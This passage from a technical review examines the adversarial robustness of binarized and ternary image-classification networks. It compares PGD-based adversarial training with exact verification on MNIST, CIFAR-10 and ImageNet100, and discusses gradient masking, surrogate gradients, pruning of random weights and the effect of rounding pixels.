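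The same construction covers an attacker who can change each pixel in a rectangular patch independently. Goyal and Dutta let the patch cover the whole image and the pixels take any value, but the problem stays hard even if each pixel can change only slightly. If every pixel starts next to the network's rounding threshold, a change of one step can make it round to either value. These results describe the worst case, so they are compatible with EEV's millisecond proofs for networks trained to be easy to verify.

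Verification becomes easy if the attacker must paint the whole patch a single shade c. Each sum in the first hidden layer then has the form mc + q, with fixed numbers m and q, so each neuron flips at most once as c increases, at c = −q/m. If that layer has 500 neurons, these flips divide the shades into at most 501 ranges, and the network's output is constant within each. A verifier can run the network on one shade from each range and repeat this for every position of the patch. This works for dense networks of any depth, without a SAT solver or special training.

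## Binarized networks trained against attacks

Exact verification found no robust images at all in most of the undefended CIFAR-10 networks it was tried on. Adversarial training is the obvious remedy. Mądry and colleagues, who made it standard, attack each training image and then adjust the weights w to reduce the loss L on the attacked version:

minimize over w the average of max L(w; x + δ, y), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

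The inner maximum in adversarial training is the loss under the strongest possible attack, and PGD approximates it. If a binarized network's gradients point PGD in the wrong direction, the network trains on weak examples. A later PGD test has the same weakness, so the network can pass it even if the training failed.

### PGD training on MNIST

Galloway and colleagues first trained with FGSM examples, introducing them for the last 5 of 15 passes through the data. With 256 filters and a budget of 0.3, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 17 to 70 percent for the full-precision network and from 16 to 41 percent for the scaled binary one, but lowered it from 78 to 58 percent for the plain binary network. Training on an attack shouldn't make a network easier to fool with that attack. The likeliest explanation is that much of the 78 percent came from masked gradients and that training unmasked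 some of them.

Researchers report that adversarial training of binary networks requires careful timing. If the attacks start too early, the network may never learn to classify unchanged images. If they start too late, the stored weights have already drifted towards −1 and +1, and small updates rarely flip their signs.

They then trained new networks with 40 iterations of PGD at a budget of 0.3. The table gives accuracy in percent under FGSM at the same budget.

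| | 64 filters | 128 filters | 256 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80.2 | 82.9 | 85 |
| Scaled binary | 67 | 74.3 | 85.6 |

The binary network starts 13 points behind and catches up at the largest width, where its lead (85.6 to 85) is smaller than the variation between training runs. Galloway and colleagues conclude that BNNs can "allocate excess capacity in response to state-of-the-art adversaries", but this table covers only one-step FGSM, the attack most likely to overstate a binary network's robustness.

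The paper's other tests add little. Under the substitute attack, both kinds of PGD-trained network with 256 filters kept about 96 percent accuracy, well above their accuracy under direct FGSM, so the attack was too weak to show a difference between them. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, adversarial training raised the plain binary network's accuracy from 22 to 29 percent at 100 iterations, but at 1,000 iterations accuracy was 19 percent with or without it. PGD training limits the change to each pixel, and it doesn't guarantee robustness to an attack that minimizes the Euclidean length of the change. The paper reports no PGD attack on the PGD-trained networks.

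### Binary weights on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ajanthan ran much stronger tests. They trained ResNet-18 on seven-step PGD examples at a budget of 8/255, once in full precision and once with each of three methods for binarizing weights. BinaryConnect rounds stored weights to their signs, while the other two methods use tanh to push continuous weights gradually towards −1 and +1. The table gives accuracies in percent at the same budget. The last row uses the better of their two repaired versions of PGD.

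| | Full precision | BinaryConnect | GD-tanh | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.73 | 41.29 | 42.77 | 41.34 |
| DeepFool | 51.01 | 42.65 | 44.78 | 43.46 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 48.43 | 40.14 | 42.94 | 40.69 |
| Repaired PGD | 47.17 | 39.34 | 42.14 | 40.67 |

Repairing the gradient lowers the accuracy under attack of binary networks trained against attacks by at most two points, compared with 9 to 47 points for undefended networks with binary weights. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was less effective than PGD on both networks it was tried on, and left the mirror descent network with 46.67 percent accuracy. Several quite different attacks leave the networks with similar accuracy, which is good evidence that the robustness is mostly real.

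It is also 5 to 8 points lower than in full precision. Repeated training runs of the binary networks differed by at most 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Gupta and Ajanthan also found that training with their repaired PGD worked about as well as training with ordinary PGD. They explain that adversarial training starts from random weights, which pass gradients well, so there is little to repair. That reasoning applies to networks with ordinary activations. They did not report an adversarially trained network with binary activations, where the surrogate derivative could give the attack inaccurate gradients from the first step.

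*Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to harder datasets, using ResNet-34 and testing with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that includes Auto-PGD and Square Attack. In the binary networks, again, only the weights are binary. Accuracies are in percent.

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | ImageNet100, 2/255 |
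|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 43.26 | 36.63 | 53.92 |
| Binary weights | 40.34 | 26.49 | 34.20 |
| Binary weights, scores normalized | 39.58 | 32.98 | 35.36 |
| Random binary weights, 99 percent pruned | 45.06 | 34.83 | 33.04 |

Binary weights lower accuracy under attack by about three points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, they lower it by nearly 20, even though the attack budget is a quarter as large. Mądry and colleagues had found that robust training needs more capacity than ordinary training, and binary weights reduce capacity. A larger network did not close the gap. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 43.24 percent for the full-precision version and 31.18 percent for the binary version, or 37.25 percent with normalized scores.

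The normalized versions have an extra batch normalization layer just before the softmax. Binary weights in the last layer make the scores very large, and Liu and colleagues show that this shrinks the gradient for correctly classified images and increases it for misclassified ones. The same saturation misled attackers on undefended networks, and here it interferes with training. The extra layer helped binary networks on CIFAR-100 but changed the full-precision results by less than 1.5 points on each of the three datasets, presumably because full-precision weights can shrink without it.

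### Pruning random weights

For the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues set every weight to −1 or +1 at random and never change it. Each weight gets a score, and the network keeps only the 1 percent of weights with the highest scores. Training uses images attacked with PGD as usual but adjusts the scores instead of the weights, so it searches for a robust set of connections. The result is a ternary network, since 99 percent of its weights are zero.

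The straight-through estimator is used only to update the scores. The path from the pixels to the output has fixed weights and ordinary activations, so an attacker gets a true gradient, and AutoAttack is a fair test here.

This network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 45.06 percent, higher than that of the full-precision ResNet-34, which has a hundred times as many weights. However, that figure is the best of dozens of settings that Liu and colleagues compared by robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and they ran the competing methods mostly with default settings. A full-precision network pruned during training reached 45.86 percent. In other architectures, pruned random weights did worse than ordinary full precision, with 39.65 percent against 41.50 in ResNet-18 and 42.72 against 43.24 in ResNet-50. On ImageNet100, the network of pruned random weights is 21 points behind.

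With this method, a very sparse ternary network can come close to the accuracy of a full-precision one on small images. Binary networks that others had trained and pruned to the same size did far worse on CIFAR-10, reaching at most 34.37 percent accuracy.

### PGD accuracy and verified accuracy

Jia and Rinard provide the best evidence for networks with binary activations, because their solver can check PGD's results against exact ones on the full test set. They trained a large convolutional BNN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with the usual surrogate derivative. The network kept 22.79 percent accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but its verified accuracy was only 11.13 percent. About half of the images that the network still classified correctly under PGD had an adversarial example that PGD missed.

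One plausible cause is that the usual surrogate passes no gradient to a neuron whose sum lies outside the range from −1 to 1. A network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by pushing its sums out of that range, where PGD has no gradient to follow. Jia and Rinard don't test this explanation, but they conclude that PGD had become ineffective and look for a better surrogate.

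Their replacement is smooth. If q = sign(r), and g(q) is the gradient of the loss with respect to q, it sets

g(r) = (1 − tanh²(αr)) · g(q)

The factor in brackets is 1 when the sum r is zero and falls towards 0 as r moves away from zero. With α = 1, a neuron whose sum is 2 receives 7 percent of the gradient, whereas the usual surrogate would give it none. A larger α concentrates the gradient on neurons close to their thresholds.

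For example, in the three-neuron score from earlier, the sums at x = 0 are −0.05, 0.9 and −0.8, and only the first neuron can flip within a budget of 0.1. The score rises if the attacker increases x. The score is the first neuron's output minus the other two, so the slope in the last column is the first factor minus the other two.

| Surrogate | Factor, sum −0.05 | Factor, sum 0.9 | Factor, sum −0.8 | Slope of the score |
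|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| tanh, α = 1 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| tanh, α = 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The usual surrogate moves the attacker left, and plain tanh barely does the same. With α = 3, the two distant neurons contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the attacker moves right and succeeds. If α is too large and few neurons are near their thresholds, the gradient almost vanishes, and multiplying several small factors across the layers shrinks it further.

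Jia and Rinard therefore choose α by trial. They run PGD with seven values of α from 0.6 to 3.0 on a sample of training images and keep the one that causes the most misclassifications. They use the same value for every neuron and choose again as training proceeds, because the best value changes with the network. They call the method adaptive gradient cancelling.

For their large networks, they also ran the exact verifier during the last ten passes through the data, on images that PGD had failed to break, and trained on the adversarial examples it found. This is practical only because their solver takes milliseconds per image. The table gives results for the four versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent.

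| | Usual | tanh | Adaptive | Adaptive, verifier's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 35.42 | 38.79 | 35.17 | 35.00 |
| PGD | 22.79 | 24.98 | 24.69 | 26.41 |
| Verified | 11.13 | 14.70 | 20.08 | 22.55 |

Verified accuracy doubles from the first column to the last, while accuracy under PGD rises by less than four points. From the second column to the third, accuracy under PGD falls slightly, but verified accuracy rises by more than five points. Someone who measured only accuracy under PGD would have rejected the better method. Each column is a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gain in verified accuracy is large.

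PGD can also misrank networks trained at different budgets. When tested at 2/255, the large CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 had 38.22 percent accuracy under PGD, and the one trained at 8/255 had 32.45 percent. Their verified accuracies were in the opposite order, at 30.49 and 31.20 percent respectively. The widest gap between PGD and verified accuracy was on MNIST, where a large network trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.3 had 86.98 percent accuracy under PGD but only 40.14 percent verified accuracy.

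Full-precision networks also show gaps between accuracy under PGD and verified accuracy. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) reports a small MNIST network, trained at a perturbation budget of 0.3, that kept 92.05 percent accuracy under PGD. An exact verifier proved 80.68 percent of the images safe and left 1.02 percent undecided, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 10 percent of the images. Binary activations make PGD less reliable, but a PGD result at a large budget is suspect in any network.

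### Zeros and capacity

Jia and Rinard ran one of the few tests of adversarially trained ternary networks, comparing two ways to place zero weights. On 40 MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the small network whose zeros came from a learned mask had 52 percent verified accuracy. One whose zeros came from a threshold had about the same ordinary accuracy but 30 percent verified accuracy, with another 5 percent of images undecided. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, verified accuracy was 18 percent with the mask and 15 percent with the threshold, a difference of one image.

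Jia and Rinard introduced the penalty on counting bounds to speed up the solver, but it seems to affect robustness as well. For the large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network without the penalty, the solver proved none of 40 test images safe and left only 5 percent undecided. With the penalty, verified accuracy on the full test set was 20.08 percent, but ordinary accuracy was much lower than without it. Jia and Rinard suggest that the penalty limits the network's capacity in a way that favours robustness.

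### Against verified full-precision networks

Jia and Rinard compare their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who trained full-precision networks of the same shapes. The table gives percentages, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The large full-precision networks were verified on only 1,000 images each.

| | Unchanged images | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MNIST, budget 0.3* | | | |
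| Binarized, small | 94.31 | 66.42 | 0 |
| Binarized, large | 96.36 | 77.59 | 0 |
| Full precision, small | 97.33 | 80.68 | 1.02 |
| Full precision, large | 97.54 | 59.6 | 24.1 |
| *CIFAR-10, budget 2/255* | | | |
| Binarized, small | 46.58 | 26.13 | 0 |
| Binarized, large | 47.35 | 30.49 | 0 |
| Full precision, small | 61.12 | 45.93 | 1.86 |
| Full precision, large | 61.41 | 41.4 | 9.6 |
| *CIFAR-10, budget 8/255* | | | |
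| Binarized, small | 37.75 | 18.93 | 0 |
| Binarized, large | 35.00 | 22.55 | 0 |
| Full precision, small | 40.45 | 20.27 | 2.47 |
| Full precision, large | 42.81 | 19.8 | 5.4 |

Jia and Rinard describe the verified accuracies of binarized and full-precision networks as comparable in most cases. That is fair for MNIST, where the best binarized network trails the best full-precision one by three points at a budget of 0.3 and by about four at 0.1. It doesn't fit CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the gap is 15 points. Their small binarized network trained at 8/255 reaches 32.18 percent at this budget, slightly better than those trained at 2/255, but still almost 14 points behind the best full-precision network.

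At 8/255, the large binarized network may not be ahead of full precision, although it scores 22.55 percent to full precision's 20.27. The binarized figure is exact because the solver settled every image, while the full-precision figures are lower bounds because some images were left undecided. If all the undecided images were safe, the small full-precision network would score 22.74 percent and the large one 25.2 percent. Among small networks, full precision is ahead even if every undecided image is counted as unsafe.

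The binarized network also misclassifies 65 percent of unchanged images. Low accuracy makes a verified score of this size less impressive, because a network that always gives the same answer would have 10 percent verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any budget. Of the images that the large binarized network classifies correctly, 64 percent are provably safe, compared with 50 to 56 percent for the small full-precision network, but the binarized network's correctly classified images are a smaller set and probably easier ones.

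The full-precision networks had made a similar sacrifice. A verifier for ReLU networks has to consider two cases for every neuron whose input can be positive or negative within the budget. Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of such neurons by adding a penalty to the training loss,

−tanh(1 + u · l)

where u and l are upper and lower bounds on the neuron's input. The penalty is lowest when both bounds have the same sign, so that the neuron can't switch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised the share of images proved safe from 7.09 to 20.27 percent, mainly because the verifier finished more often. Ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69 to 40.45 percent and accuracy under PGD from 31.28 to 26.78. The network without the penalty may well have been the more robust one, but the verifier was too slow to tell. Both sides of the comparison are thus networks shaped for their verifiers.

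Higher full-precision results also existed at the time, and Xiao and colleagues list some from certification. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) reported 53.89 percent certified accuracy at 2/255. *Differentiable abstract interpretation for provably robust neural networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) reported 35.20 percent on 500 images at 7.65/255, with 54.20 percent ordinary accuracy. This certified accuracy is nearly 13 points above that of the best binarized network at almost the same budget. Full-precision certification has improved since. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the highest certified accuracy yet for ReLU networks in all its tests, although its average gain over the previous best on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet was only 0.37 points.

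The solver's speed does make some other defences easy to check. Jia and Rinard combined their two MNIST networks and rejected any image on which the networks disagreed. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker could make both networks choose the same wrong class for 17.21 percent of images, compared with 22.41 percent for the large network alone. An attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer has an easier task, because making the networks disagree is enough.

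### The effect of rounding the pixels

The comparison has another flaw, which matters most on MNIST. Before the first layer, Jia and Rinard round each pixel to the nearest multiple of a step s, but Xiao and colleagues don't. For adversarial training at a budget of ε, Jia and Rinard recommend s = 2ε, which is 0.6 for a budget of 0.3, but they used 0.61. Each pixel then becomes 0, 0.61 or 1.22, with thresholds at 0.305 and 0.915.

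| Original pixel | Range at budget 0.3 | Values after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 or 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.31 to 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.61 or 1.22 |

Even at this budget, a black pixel stays below the first threshold, so most of an MNIST image is out of the attacker's reach. White pixels are more exposed, because lowering one from 1 to 0.9 takes it across a threshold and changes the network's input by 0.61. The attacker can dim the strokes of a digit or alter their grey edges but can't draw anything on the background.

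This protection comes from the rounding, which would work in front of any network. The full-precision networks lacked it and still did better on MNIST, so binarization probably worsens results there by more than the three points in the table.

On CIFAR-10 the rounding may have hurt the binarized networks instead, because any pixel that crosses a threshold jumps by about 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. At a budget of 2/255, the jump is eight times the attacker's change, so some of the 15-point deficit could come from the rounding. At 8/255, the jump is only twice the attacker's change, but if pixel values are evenly spread, about 98 percent of them can cross a threshold.

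Jia and Rinard tested a few step sizes and found no noticeable difference in accuracy on unchanged images, but they did not measure robustness at different step sizes. Neither they nor Xiao and colleagues trained a full-precision network on rounded pixels. Either experiment would help separate the two effects. The first requires only changing a setting, since a step of 1/255 reproduces ordinary 8-bit images, but the formulas would grow and the solver would probably slow down.
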